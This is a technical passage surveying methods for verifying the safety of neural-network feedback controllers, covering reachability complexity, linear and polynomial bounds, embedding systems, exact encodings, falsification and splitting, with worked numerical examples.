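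Bak and Tran did prove that the system with rounded inputs is safe, but only when the own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes and 3.7 million checks. It does not apply to the original networks with unrounded inputs. It also rules out collisions only at one-second intervals. At these speeds the aircraft can approach each other at up to 2,400 feet per second, so one could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone within an interval. Neither limitation affects the collisions they replayed.

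The collisions show that the properties proved for the individual networks were not enough to keep the aircraft apart, even under ideal conditions. The proofs of those properties can still be correct.

### The complexity of exact answers

Moving from a network to a loop also changes how hard the exact question is. For a single ReLU network, the question is whether some permitted input leads to a target set, which Katz and colleagues showed is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the evidence can be a list of which neurons are active. Once this list is fixed, the network is affine, and linear programming can find a suitable input or show that none exists for that list. The difficulty is the number of possible lists, which can be as high as 2^n for n neurons.

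If the plant is linear, the same reasoning applies to T steps of the loop, with one list for each step. The limit rises from 2^n to 2^(nT), so for the TORA controller with 300 neurons and 20 control periods, the exponent would grow from 300 to 6,000. A verifier usually has far fewer cases to check, because many neurons stay active or inactive over the whole input region and it has to split only the others.

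More precise results exist for piecewise affine maps, which divide the state space into finitely many polyhedra and apply an affine function on each. A ReLU network can represent any continuous map of this kind. If that network is the controller and the plant is x(t+1) = u(t), each step of the closed loop applies the map once.

Bazille, Bournez and colleagues (2016), in *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability*, study whether some state in an initial region reaches a target region within T steps under a continuous piecewise affine map on [0, 1]^d, with polyhedra described by rational numbers. This problem is NP-complete for every dimension d ≥ 2 if the input size is measured with T written in unary, as a string of T marks. They leave open its complexity when T is written in binary. Safety means that no initial state reaches the target, so proving safety over T steps is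 coNP-complete when T is in unary.

Two state variables are enough because a real number can store many choices in its digits. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to a goal B. For example, the numbers could be 3, 5 and 6, with B = 9. One state variable stores a counter and a running sum. The other stores a choice for each number as a digit in base 5, where 4 means "take" and 1 means "skip". At each step, the map reads the next digit, adds the corresponding number if the digit is 4, and removes the digit. If the digits are 4, 1, 4, the sum runs 0, 3, 3, 9 and reaches the goal. The initial region contains all eight combinations of choices, or 2^n for n numbers, so deciding whether any state reaches the target solves the subset-sum problem. The region also contains points that encode no choice, and much of the proof is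 about controlling their trajectories.

Following a single initial state for T steps takes only T evaluations of the map, but covering the whole initial set is hard.

Bazille and colleagues recall that the region-to-region question without a time limit is undecidable in dimension 2 and above. The counter-machine proof by Schilling and Zimmermann used three stored numbers. If every step rounds the state down to a multiple of 2^(−n), only finitely many states remain, and the question becomes decidable and, in these dimensions, PSPACE-complete with n written in unary. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the input size, though possibly after a very long computation. The result applies when the entire state is rounded, but a digital controller rounds only its own numbers, not the state of the physical plant.

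Reachability from one initial point to one target point is also undecidable in two dimensions. In one dimension, nobody knows whether it is decidable, even for maps with only two intervals, according to *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* (2023).

| Question about a repeated piecewise affine map | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does some state in a region reach a target region within T steps? | continuous map, d ≥ 2, T in unary | NP-complete |
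| The same without a time limit, with rounding | continuous map, d ≥ 2, multiples of 2^(−n), n in unary | PSPACE-complete |
| The same without a time limit, without rounding | continuous map, d ≥ 2 | undecidable |
| Does one given point ever reach another? | d = 2 | undecidable |
| Does one given point ever reach another? | d = 1 | open, even with two intervals |

These results concern whole classes of maps, and the question can be easier for a narrower class. Varonka and Watanabe (2025), in *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators*, study the maps that compute the values of states in Markov decision processes, which model repeated choices with random outcomes. For these maps, the point-to-point question is decidable in two dimensions. It is also decidable in any dimension if the target is not a fixed point, or if one of the two points is at least as large as the other in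 every coordinate.

Sound but inexact bounds take much less computation than exact answers. CROWN, a widely used method that encloses a network's output between two affine functions of its input, needs on the order of k²M³ operations for k layers of M neurons, as Jafarpour and colleagues report. Applying it separately at each of T steps multiplies the number of operations by T. Treating the unrolled loop as a single network with kT layers multiplies it by T², ignoring the plant's computation. For 20 steps, this takes 400 times as many operations as a single pass instead of 20 times as many, but the bounds can account for how the states at different steps depend on each other.

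## Methods that keep the plant and the controller linked

An analysis that passes only the network's output range to the plant loses the controller's stabilising effect. It can keep this effect by describing the output as a function of the state. The function can be approximate, as long as the analysis also bounds its error.

### Linear bounds

The simplest description of this kind is a pair of linear bounds, two affine functions with the network between them on a region E:

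a₁x + b₁ ≤ N(x) ≤ a₂x + b₂ for every x in E.

For a ReLU network, the derivation starts with a single neuron whose input z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0 the neuron outputs z, and if u ≤ 0 it outputs 0, so one line describes it exactly in either case. If l < 0 < u, the graph bends at zero and needs two lines:

- The chord between the end points (l, 0) and (u, u) lies on or above the graph, because the ReLU is convex. This gives ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).
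- Any line through the bend with a slope α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the graph, so ReLU(z) ≥ αz.

Li and colleagues give the bounds in this form and leave α open. On a symmetric interval [−s, s], the chord is z/2 + s/2, and α = 1/2 makes the lower line parallel to it:

z/2 ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + s/2.

These two lines are enough to prove that the scalar loop is safe. Its controller is u = ReLU(−0.7x) − ReLU(0.7x). For x in [−r, r], both neurons receive inputs between −0.7r and 0.7r, so s = 0.7r and

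−0.35x ≤ ReLU(−0.7x) ≤ −0.35x + 0.35r,
0.35x ≤ ReLU(0.7x) ≤ 0.35x + 0.35r.

The upper bound on u takes the first neuron's upper line minus the second neuron's lower line, and the lower bound does the reverse:

−0.7x − 0.35r ≤ u ≤ −0.7x + 0.35r.

In the plant x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t), the terms 1.2x and −0.7x now combine to 0.5x. The next state is 0.5x, with an error of at most 0.35r from the bounds and at most 0.1 from the disturbance. The next radius is therefore at most

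0.5r + 0.35r + 0.1 = 0.85r + 0.1.

The radius starts at 1, then shrinks to 0.95 and 0.9075. After one step, every state that started in [−1, 1] lies in [−0.95, 0.95], so [−1, 1] is invariant. That interval contains the initial set and lies inside the safe region [−1.2, 1.2], so the loop is safe for all time. With the output range alone, the computed radius after one step was 2.0.

The bound is still looser than the exact 0.5r + 0.1, so the computed radius tends to about 0.67 instead of the true 0.2. The safe region is invariant for disturbances up to 0.6, but these linear bounds prove invariance only up to 0.18.

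### The best slope depends on the plant

Every α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound. On a symmetric interval, every α also leaves the same area, s², between the two lines, so there is no reason to prefer one value when looking at the neuron alone. In the loop, however, the choice of α can determine whether the proof succeeds, because the next radius of the scalar loop is at most (1.2 − 0.7α)r + 0.1.

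The table compares this loop with the one whose controller has weights −1.7 and 1.7, and whose true behaviour is x(t+1) = −0.5x(t) + w(t).

| Lower slope α | Next radius, weights ±0.7 | Next radius, weights ±1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2r + 0.1 | 1.2r + 0.1 |
| about 0.21 | 1.06r + 0.1 | 0.85r + 0.1 |
| 1/2 | 0.85r + 0.1 | 1.35r + 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5r + 0.1 | 2.2r + 0.1 |
| exact | 0.5r + 0.1 | 0.5r + 0.1 |

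With α = 1, the bounds give the exact radius for the first loop and the worst result in the table for the second. A slope of 1 overstates how strongly the network reacts to the state. This happens to balance the first plant's growth, but it makes the result worse for the second loop, where the controller already overshoots. A tool can therefore get much better results by choosing α to suit the plant.

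### Passing bounds through a whole network

A network with several layers needs the same replacement many times. CROWN, which Li and colleagues build on, works from the output back to the input:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons.
2. For an upper bound, replace each neuron that has a positive weight by its upper line and each neuron that has a negative weight by its lower line.
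3. Insert the formula for the neurons' inputs, which is affine in the outputs of the layer before.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's input x remains.

Step 2 requires the limits l and u for every neuron. According to Li and colleagues, the tightest simple way to get them is to run the same procedure on the part of the network that leads to each neuron. They compare the computing time of one backward pass to that of a gradient calculation.

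Working backwards preserves relations that a forward calculation with ranges loses. For example, ReLU(x + 2) − ReLU(x + 1) is always 1 for x in [−1, 1], since both neurons are always active. The backward procedure gives this result because the two x terms cancel. A forward calculation subtracts the range [0, 2] from [1, 3] and gets [−1, 3].

The procedure also handles the plant's operations, provided each has linear bounds. For a product xy with both factors in [−1, 1], one lower bound is −x − y − 1. On an interval where sine is concave, the chord bounds it from below and a tangent bounds it from above. The verifier can therefore treat f(x, N(x)) as a single expression that includes the network.

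### Linear and semidefinite programmes

For a linear plant x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + c + w(t), Everett and colleagues enclose the next reachable set in a polytope. They choose a list of directions and, for each direction a, bound a·x(t+1) from above. The resulting inequalities define the polytope.

Each direction uses the upper linear bound for every control input that increases a·x(t+1), and the lower one for every input that decreases it. This leaves an affine function m·x + n, which the method maximises over the current set. If that set is a polytope, the maximisation is a linear programme, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. If it is a box with centre x̄ and half-widths ε₁, ε₂, …, the answer has a closed form:

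m·x̄ + |m₁|ε₁ + |m₂|ε₂ + … + n.

Everett and colleagues report that the closed form gives the same bounds about ten times faster. In the scalar loop, m = 0.5 and n = 0.35r + 0.1.

A good choice of directions can remove some of the network's error altogether. Consider a mass on a line with position x₁ and speed x₂:

x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + x₂(t) + 0.5u(t), x₂(t+1) = x₂(t) + u(t).

The two input terms cancel in x₁ − 0.5x₂, so its next value is x₁(t) + 0.5x₂(t) regardless of the network's output. A polytope with a face normal to this direction can represent this exactly, but a box has no such face.

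The same formulation covers noise and actuator limits. Sensor noise enlarges the region on which CROWN has to bound the network, and both sensor noise and disturbances add their worst-case contribution to n. To limit the control input to a range from u_min to u_max, Everett and colleagues append two ReLU layers to the network:

v = ReLU(N(x) − u_min), y = ReLU(u_max − u_min − v), u = u_max − y.

Adding neurons reproduces the limits exactly, but the method must then relax those neurons too, which can loosen the result. The lower bounding line for each added neuron needs slope zero, because any other slope could let the bounds exceed the limits.

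Linear bounds relax each neuron separately. A semidefinite programme, which optimises over matrices with no negative eigenvalues, can also use quadratic relations. For example, y = ReLU(z) holds exactly when y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. Reach-SDP (Hu and colleagues, 2020) relaxes quadratic conditions of this kind and solves the resulting programme at each step.

Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their linear programmes give looser enclosures than semidefinite programmes, but they compute them much faster. They use some of the saved time to divide the initial set into pieces, and report a fivefold reduction in conservatism in 150 times less computation time than the earlier method. The improvement in tightness comes from the division, not from the linear bounds themselves. They also applied their method to a system with 270 states.

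### Inclusion functions and embedding systems

Jafarpour and colleagues start with a continuous-time system and represent every set as a box. Their basic tool is an inclusion function, which takes the lower and upper corners of a box and returns lower and upper bounds on a given function over that box. A natural inclusion function combines known bounds for elementary operations such as squares and sines. A Jacobian-based inclusion function uses bounds on the function's derivatives.

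For one variable, suppose the derivative of g lies between J₁ and J₂ on the interval [p, q]. Starting from the corner p, where g has the value g(p),

g(p) + min(J₁, 0)·(q − p) ≤ g(z) ≤ g(p) + max(J₂, 0)·(q − p).

For g(z) = z³ on [−1, 1], the derivative lies between 0 and 3. Starting from the corner −1, this bounds g within [−1, 5], and starting from the corner 1 bounds it within [−5, 1]. Both bounds are valid, so g lies in their intersection [−1, 1], which is its exact range. Starting from the midpoint gives the wider interval [−3, 3].

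Neither the natural form nor the cornered form always gives tighter bounds. Jafarpour and colleagues test both on the functions (x₁ + x₂)² and x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, with each variable between −0.1 and 0.1. The natural form gives [0, 0.04] and [−0.22, 0.22], and the cornered form gives [−0.12, 0.16] and [−0.18, 0.22]. The natural form is exact for the first function and the cornered form for the second, so intersecting their intervals gives the exact range of both. The natural form took about 2 microseconds to compute and the cornered form about 62.

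Jafarpour and colleagues follow a box through time by building an embedding system, which has two variables for each state variable of the plant: the lower and upper ends of its interval. The upper end's rate of change is an upper bound on the state variable's rate of change over the face of the box where that variable is at its maximum. The lower end's rate is a lower bound over the opposite face. No state on a face can therefore move outwards faster than the face itself, so one trajectory of the embedding system gives a box for each time that contains the reachable set at that time.

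The inclusion function can account for the controller in two ways. The interconnection form, as before, uses bounds on the network's output for each face of the box. The interaction form expands the plant to first order around a corner of the box, substitutes the network's linear bounds, and adds up the coefficients of each state variable before bounding the result, so the plant's terms and the controller's terms can cancel.

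For the earlier plant with the controller u = −3x₁ − 3x₂, the bounds on the faces of a centred box are now the rates at which its half-widths ξ₁ and ξ₂ change. The first rate is ξ₁′ = −2ξ₁ + ξ₂ in all three treatments. The second is ξ₂′ = 4ξ₁ + ξ₂ using the controller's output range over the whole box, ξ₂′ = 4ξ₁ − 5ξ₂ in the interconnection form, and ξ₂′ = 2ξ₁ − 5ξ₂ in the interaction form. Solving these equations from ξ₁ = ξ₂ = 1 gives the following boxes.

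| Treatment of the controller | ξ₁ at time 1 | ξ₂ at time 1 | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| output range on the whole box | 2.99 | 11.8 | grows like e^(2t) |
| interconnection | 0.368 | 0.368 | shrinks like e^(−t) |
| interaction | 0.262 | 0.149 | shrinks like e^(−1.44t) |
| smallest box around the true set | 0.113 | 0.076 | shrinks like e^(−3t) |

With the controller switched off, both half-widths at time 1 would also be 0.368, so from this start the interconnection form proves no tighter bound than the uncontrolled plant would achieve. The interaction form's remaining excess is wrapping error from using boxes.

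Jafarpour and colleagues prove that, for linear plants, the interaction form is never looser than the interconnection form. This guarantee does not hold for nonlinear plants. On a four-state bicycle model, the interaction form was more accurate at first, but over longer times its bounds on the derivatives became too wide. Intersecting the two forms gave a better result than either alone. Bounding the derivatives one variable at a time also helped, with little extra computation.

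For linear plants in discrete time, the interaction form computes the same one-step bound as Everett and colleagues' closed form. On the mass-on-a-line plant above, with a small ReLU controller and five steps, Jafarpour and colleagues' tool reached a final area of 0.0099 in 1.8 seconds. Everett and colleagues' method with 16 equal pieces reached 0.010 in 3.1 seconds. Since the bound is the same, the advantage must come from how the tool divides the sets and from the implementation.

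The main strength of embedding systems is that they can handle many state variables. Jafarpour and colleagues tested this on a platoon of vehicles moving in a plane, each with four state variables. A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons steers the leader, and each of the other vehicles follows the one ahead using a conventional tracking rule. The team computed the motion over 1.5 seconds and compared their runtimes with those of the tools POLAR and JuliaReach.

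| Vehicles | State variables | Interconnection (s) | Interaction (s) | POLAR (s) | JuliaReach (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 9.4 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.40 | 1.4 | 14 | 13 |
| 9 | 36 | 0.57 | 3.1 | 43 | 60 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.0 | 9.7 | 316 | failed |
| 50 | 200 | 2.4 | 46 | 4,256 | failed |

POLAR and JuliaReach solved an easier problem, because their runs left out the disturbances and the limit on acceleration. The network has four inputs however long the platoon is, so the experiment measures only how the methods scale with the size of the plant. A controller that reads all 200 variables could be much harder to analyze. The table compares only runtime. The interaction form gave visibly smaller boxes than the interconnection form, but Jafarpour and colleagues do not report how the boxes compare with the other tools' sets.

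The theorem concerns the exact trajectory of the embedding system, but the experiments approximate that trajectory with the forward Euler method, so a full proof for the continuous plant would also need a bound on the integration error. The boxes also become too large over long horizons. Jafarpour and colleagues verified three problems from the 2022 competition and report that the overestimate of the reachable set grew too large on the others. On one of the three, the TORA cart, their tool took 5.6 seconds and POLAR took 0.14 seconds.

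### Taylor models and polynomial fits

A polynomial can approximate a network more closely than a straight line can. On [−1, 1], the parallel lines approximate the ReLU as z/2 + 1/4 with an error of at most 1/4, while the quadratic z/2 + z²/2 + 1/16 has an error of at most 1/16. Dutta and colleagues use this idea in their work with Sherlock. They fit a polynomial to sampled outputs of the whole network, then bound its largest error over the entire region. The result is sound because this bound also covers the points that were not sampled. For the scalar controller, the fitted polynomial would be −0.7x, with no error.

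A Taylor model, which consists of a polynomial and an error interval, can represent the result. Each time the controller takes a reading, tools that use Taylor models express the control input as a function of the variables that describe the current set. They then compute how the set evolves over the control period in short steps, treating the control input as an extra variable whose rate of change is zero.

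Each short step uses Picard iteration, which repeatedly substitutes an approximate solution into the integral form of the differential equation:

x(τ) = x₀ + ∫₀^τ f(x(s), u) ds.

Take the plant x′ = x + u with the sampled controller u = −2x₀, where x₀ lies in [−1, 1] and the step lasts 0.1 seconds. Starting from the constant x₀, two iterations give

p(τ) = x₀(1 − τ − τ²/2).

To find an error interval, the tool guesses one, adds it to the polynomial and iterates again. Suppose the guess is [−0.0002, 0.0002]. The new error is at most 0.1³/6 + 0.1 · 0.0002, or about 0.00019. This lies within the guess, which proves that the guess contains the true error. If the new error is larger than the guess, the tool tries a wider interval or a shorter step.

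The set has radius 0.895 at the end of the step because the control input u is written as −2x₀, which lets u and x₀ partly cancel. If u could take any value in [−2, 2] regardless of x₀, the radius would be 1.316.

A polynomial of higher degree can fit curved sets better, but it needs many more coefficients. A cubic has 455 coefficients in 12 variables and about 1.4 million in 200. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* presents DiffReach, a tool that avoids this growth by keeping only linear terms and products of time with a single variable. The size of the description then grows with the square of the number of state variables. For a given number of variables the size is fixed, which suits graphics processors.

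DiffReach bounds the network with CROWN and requires the upper and lower lines to have the same slope. The two lines then form a linear Taylor model, as in −0.7x ± 0.35r, which the plant calculation can use directly. According to the paper, POLAR and CROWN-Reach typically turn a Taylor model into intervals before bounding the network, and so discard relations between the state variables. But Jafarpour and colleagues list POLAR among the methods that capture the interaction between plant and controller. Both descriptions can be right, because a tool that computes linear bounds on a box and then inserts the Taylor model for x keeps the link between state and control input. However, the box may include combinations of state variables that never occur, which make the bounds looser than necessary.

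*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* compares DiffReach with immrax, which propagates boxes, on a simulated quadrotor. immrax was slightly faster, but up to 95% of its tubes grew without limit because of numerical overflow. Another test used six coupled quadrotors with a total of 72 state variables. After 100 steps of 0.02 seconds, DiffReach's enclosure was on average 1.37 times as wide in the position variables as a set of 100,000 sampled trajectories. The computation took 0.2 seconds, compared with 0.14 for one quadrotor. For a planar arm with ten joints, the enclosure of the arm's tip was nearly twice as wide as the samples in both directions.

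### Polynomial zonotopes

CORA represents its sets as polynomial zonotopes, which can also keep quadratic relations between the state and the network's output. In the scalar loop, write x = rβ with β in [−1, 1], and describe each neuron by the quadratic above, scaled to its input range [−0.7r, 0.7r]:

- ReLU(−0.7x) = 0.7r(−β/2 + β²/2 + 1/16), with an error of at most 0.7r/16;
- ReLU(0.7x) = 0.7r(β/2 + β²/2 + 1/16), with the same error bound.

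When the controller subtracts the second neuron's output from the first's, the β² terms and the constants cancel, leaving −0.7x with an error of at most 0.0875r. The next radius is at most 0.5875r + 0.1, and the long-run radius is about 0.24, close to the true value of 0.2. The β² terms cancel because both neurons share the same β, and they would not cancel if a method gave each neuron its own coefficient.

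This precision makes the description larger. Squaring an expression with 20 coefficients can produce 210 different products, and every neuron whose graph bends within its input range adds a new coefficient for its error. The next layer starts from this longer expression, so tools have to simplify the set regularly, as they do with ordinary zonotopes.

### Exact encodings

An exact method does not replace the bent graph of a ReLU by anything larger. A mixed-integer programme describes it with a variable δ that can only be 0 or 1. For an input z between l and u, the output y satisfies

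y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

These conditions force y = z if δ = 1 and y = 0 if δ = 0. With a linear plant, an analyst can write T steps of the loop in this way and use a solver to check whether any permitted trajectory ends in the unsafe set. The answer is exact up to the solver's numerical tolerance. If δ can take any value from 0 to 1, the conditions describe the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The problem is then an ordinary linear programme, but its answer may be inconclusive.

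In the worst case, each bending neuron at each step doubles the number of combinations the solver has to try.

Hybrid zonotopes store the same binary choices in a set that the next step can use. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) extends the approach to networks with memory. Each layer of a recurrent network receives its own output from the previous step and the current output of the layer before it. In the paper's loop, the controller and the plant model are both recurrent ReLU networks, and every memory value starts at zero.

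When a network has memory, the set of states reachable at one step does not determine the next set, because two trajectories can pass through the same state with different memories and then continue to different states. Zhang and Xu instead compute the set of all pairs (x₁, x_t), where x₁ is an initial state and x_t is the state it leads to at step t. To combine a layer's current input with its memory, they join the two sets so that both keep using the same coefficients. An ordinary product of the sets would lose the dependency between input and memory by allowing any input to occur with any memory.

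Restricting x₁ in these pairs to the initial set gives the forward reachable set, and restricting x_t to a target set gives the backward one. Both sets are exact for ReLU networks, and the method computes them without expanding the recurrent network into one large feedforward network. The exactness holds only for the recurrent model of the plant, which includes no disturbances.

Each bending neuron adds binary coefficients, so Zhang and Xu let the user limit the number of coefficients. The method ranks the neurons by the area of their triangle, |l|u/2, and relaxes some of them to stay within the limit. The area is 0.05 for a neuron with inputs in [−0.1, 1] and 0.5 for one with inputs in [−1, 1], so relaxing the first adds less excess. If the limit is high enough that no neuron has to be relaxed, the result remains exact.

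### Boxing each step or carrying bounds across steps

Methods differ not only in how they describe the network but also in what they keep from one step to the next. A method can reduce each enclosure to a box and start the next step from that box, or it can keep expressing the state in terms of the initial state and all earlier disturbances and errors.

In the scalar loop with parallel lines, this choice makes no difference. Carrying the expressions through two steps gives

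x(2) = 0.25x(0) + 0.5e(0) + 0.5w(0) + e(1) + w(1),

where e(0) and e(1) are the errors of the linear bounds, at most 0.35 and 0.3325. The terms add up to a radius of 0.9075, the same as before, because this loop has no wrapping error to avoid.

With two variables, the difference can be large. For example, suppose the loop rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by a factor of 0.8, and bounding the network adds an error to each variable of up to 5% of the current half-width. If the initial set is the square [−1, 1]², enclosing the states in a new box at every step multiplies the half-width by about 1.18 per step. Carrying the initial state and all the errors as separate terms avoids almost all of this growth.

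| Step | Half-width with re-boxing | Half-width with terms carried |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 1.95 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 3.79 | 0.32 |

The loop without network errors has a half-width of 0.17 at step eight. As with the zonotopes earlier, the carried description gains two terms at every step, while re-boxing always uses two.

An analyst can also keep a box but add variables to it. For the TORA cart, Jafarpour and colleagues track x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ along with the original state variables, which gives the set diagonal faces. In the rotating loop, these two extra variables would eliminate the wrapping error, because each 45-degree turn swaps the axes and the diagonals. The extra variables depend on the plant, and a loop that rotated by another angle would need different ones.

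Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes carry the dependence on the initial set from step to step, but they fix the approximation of the network at each step before moving to the next. CROWN can instead treat all the steps as one long expression and work backwards through it to the initial state. It then uses the lines that bound a neuron at an early step according to their effect on the final state. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* compared bounding all steps together with DiffReach's step-by-step calculation, using a plant model with three hidden layers of 96 neurons and random weights. Over ten steps and 128 initial sets, bounding all steps together gave slightly smaller sets, but DiffReach was about 100 times faster.

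Based on CROWN's operation count, the speed-up for ten steps should be only about tenfold, so much of the measured speed-up probably comes from the implementation. The test also used an untrained network with no feedback controller, so it may not show how much a joint calculation would gain when a controller repeatedly corrects the state.

Even when a method keeps more dependencies, its computed sets can grow without bound over a long horizon. The same paper extended its quadrotor tests to five times the original horizon. With the continuous-time plant and a neural controller, 42% of the computed tubes grew without bound. Among the rest, the median enclosure had 18.6 times the volume of the set found by dense sampling.

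## When the enclosure leaves the safe region

An enclosure that leaves the safe region does not by itself show that the loop is unsafe. A verification tool therefore returns one of three verdicts:

- proved safe, if every enclosure lies in the safe region;
- violated, if the tool has found a permitted trajectory that enters the unsafe set;
- inconclusive, if it has done neither.

In the scalar loop, the verdict can be inconclusive whether the system is safe or unsafe. The table varies the disturbance bound d but keeps the same controller, initial set [−1, 1] and safe region [−1.2, 1.2]. The true radius follows r(t+1) = 0.5r(t) + d, while the parallel linear bounds give 0.85r(t) + d.

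| d | True radius at steps 1 and 2 | Computed radius at step 1 | Verdict from the bounds | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.95 | proved safe | safe for all time |
| 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1.35 | inconclusive | safe for all time |
| 0.7 | 1.2, 1.3 | 1.55 | inconclusive | unsafe at step 2 |

To settle an inconclusive case, an analyst can look for a violating trajectory or make the enclosure tighter.

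### Searching for a violating trajectory

Falsification tools usually score each run by its robustness, a number that is negative when the run violates the specification. For the scalar loop, the robustness of a trajectory is the smallest value of 1.2 − |x(t)| over all steps. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) describes the usual procedure, which runs the system on an input signal, computes the robustness, and changes the signal in search of a lower value. The procedure stops when the robustness turns negative or when it reaches its limit on time or runs. It uses only the system's inputs and outputs, so it doesn't need access to the network's weights.

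With d = 0.7 and a horizon of two steps, the search can vary x(0), w(0) and w(1). If it starts from x(0) = 0.8 and w(0) = w(1) = 0.4, the state stays at 0.8 and the robustness is 0.4. Raising w(1) to 0.7 moves the final state to 1.1 and lowers the robustness to 0.1. Raising w(0) to 0.7 as well gives the states 0.8, 1.1 and 1.25 and lowers the robustness to −0.05, so the loop is unsafe. With d = 0.5, no search could find an unsafe trajectory, but a failed search would leave the verdict inconclusive.

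*NExG* (2022) searches for a violation by picking a state z in the unsafe set, finding the time at which a first trajectory comes closest to z, and generating further trajectories aimed at z at that time. The system may be unable to reach z at that time, but aiming at z can still guide the search towards a violation.

A failed safety proof also provides a candidate counterexample to check. For d = 0.5, the computed radius of 1.35 comes from x = 1, w = 0.5 and a control input of −0.35. The network actually outputs −0.7 at x = 1, so the real trajectory reaches only 1 and the candidate is spurious. For d = 0.7, starting at x = 1 and applying the largest disturbance twice gives 1.2 and then 1.3, which is a real violation.

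Spurious candidates also arise when the search uses a learned model in place of the real system. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) fits a network to the system's rate of change, turns the network into a formula, and computes an input that makes the formula violate the specification. It accepts the input as a counterexample only if the real system also violates the specification in an experiment. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) simulates each candidate in the original model, excludes the spurious ones, and searches again.

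### Why the simulation needs an enclosure of its own

A simulation of the original plant can still be wrong, because a computer usually solves a differential equation only approximately. A weight on a frictionless spring, x″ = −x, that starts at rest at x = 1 swings between −1 and 1 forever. The forward Euler rule with a time step of 0.1 multiplies the size of the swing by √1.01 at each step, so after one full swing, or about 63 steps, the simulated weight is at 1.37. If the safe region is |x| ≤ 1.2, the simulation shows a violation that never happens. Higher numerical precision would not help, because the error comes from the integration rule, not rounding.

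An analyst can rule out such errors by enclosing the single trajectory with the methods normally used to enclose whole reachable sets. The initial set is one point and the disturbance is one fixed signal, so the enclosure usually stays thin. The enclosure proves a violation only if all of it lies in the unsafe set at some time. For example, if a simulation puts x at 1.25 with a proven error of at most 0.01, the true value lies between 1.24 and 1.26, which is unsafe. With an error bound of 0.1, the range would be 1.15 to 1.35, and the candidate would stay unconfirmed until a more precise computation narrowed it. CORA rechecks violating runs with set-based methods for this purpose.

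### Splitting

If no violation turns up, the analyst can try to tighten the enclosure by dividing the problem into pieces. In the scalar loop, the linear bounds are loose because each neuron's input changes sign on [−1, 1]. If the interval is cut at x = 0, neither neuron's input changes sign on either half, so the bounds become exact. On [0, 1], they give u = −0.7x. With d = 0.1, [0, 1] moves to [−0.1, 0.6] and [−1, 0] moves to [−0.6, 0.1], so the first-step radius falls from 0.95 to the exact value of 0.6.

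The same cut settles the inconclusive case d = 0.5. The two halves move to [−0.5, 1] and [−1, 0.5], both of which lie in the initial set. The initial set is therefore invariant, so the loop is safe for all time.

Branch and bound applies such cuts automatically. It keeps a list of open pieces, which at first contains only the whole problem, and repeats these steps:

1. Take a piece from the list and compute bounds on it.
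2. If the bounds prove the claim for this piece, discard the piece.
3. If a search finds a counterexample in the piece, stop with the verdict "violated".
4. Otherwise split the piece in two and put both parts back on the list.

When the list is empty, the system is safe, because every trajectory belongs to at least one discarded piece. Most of the computation goes to the difficult pieces.

As with the boxes in a certificate check, every added variable multiplies the number of pieces. Splitting each variable's range into ten parts gives 10 pieces for the scalar loop and a million for a rotating rigid body with six state variables. Disturbances count as variables too. If the unicycle's speed error can change in each of its 50 control periods, there are 54 quantities to split, and halving each range once gives about 18 quadrillion pieces. Branch and bound avoids most of them if a few cuts are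 enough, but in the worst case the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Splitting may also never finish. For a ReLU network and a linear plant, there are only finitely many combinations of active and inactive neurons, so an exact method can work through them all. For a nonlinear plant, the bounds get tighter as the pieces shrink but may never become exact. If a trajectory just touches the edge of the safe region, the method may keep splitting the pieces around it until it runs out of time or memory and returns an inconclusive verdict.

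In the scalar loop, cutting the state's range at zero makes both neurons linear on each side of the cut. In a network with several inputs, a neuron may bend along a slanted line such as x₁ = x₂, which a cut in a single variable cannot follow. A tool can instead split the neuron into two cases, one where its input is at least zero and one where it is at most zero.

The bounding method has to make use of this extra condition. Suppose we want an upper bound on x₁ − x₂, where both variables lie in [−1, 1] and the split has added the condition x₂ − x₁ ≥ 0. Ignoring the condition gives 2. For any β ≥ 0, adding β(x₂ − x₁) can only raise the quantity wherever the condition holds, so the maximum of

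x₁ − x₂ + β(x₂ − x₁)

over the whole square is also a valid bound. It is 1 for β = 0.5 and 0 for β = 1, which is exact. β-CROWN, an extension of CROWN, optimises such multipliers together with the slopes α of the lower bounding lines.

### CLIPPER

Cutting the initial set becomes less effective as the horizon grows. In the scalar loop with d = 0.1, the piece that starts in [0, 1] moves to [−0.1, 0.6]. This interval again contains zero, where both neurons bend, so parallel linear bounds give a second-step radius of 0.46 instead of the exact 0.4. The sign of x(1) = 0.5x(0) + w(0) depends on both x(0) and w(0), so no finite number of cuts in each separately would fix the sign on every piece. A single cut at x(1) = 0 fixes it and gives the exact radius.

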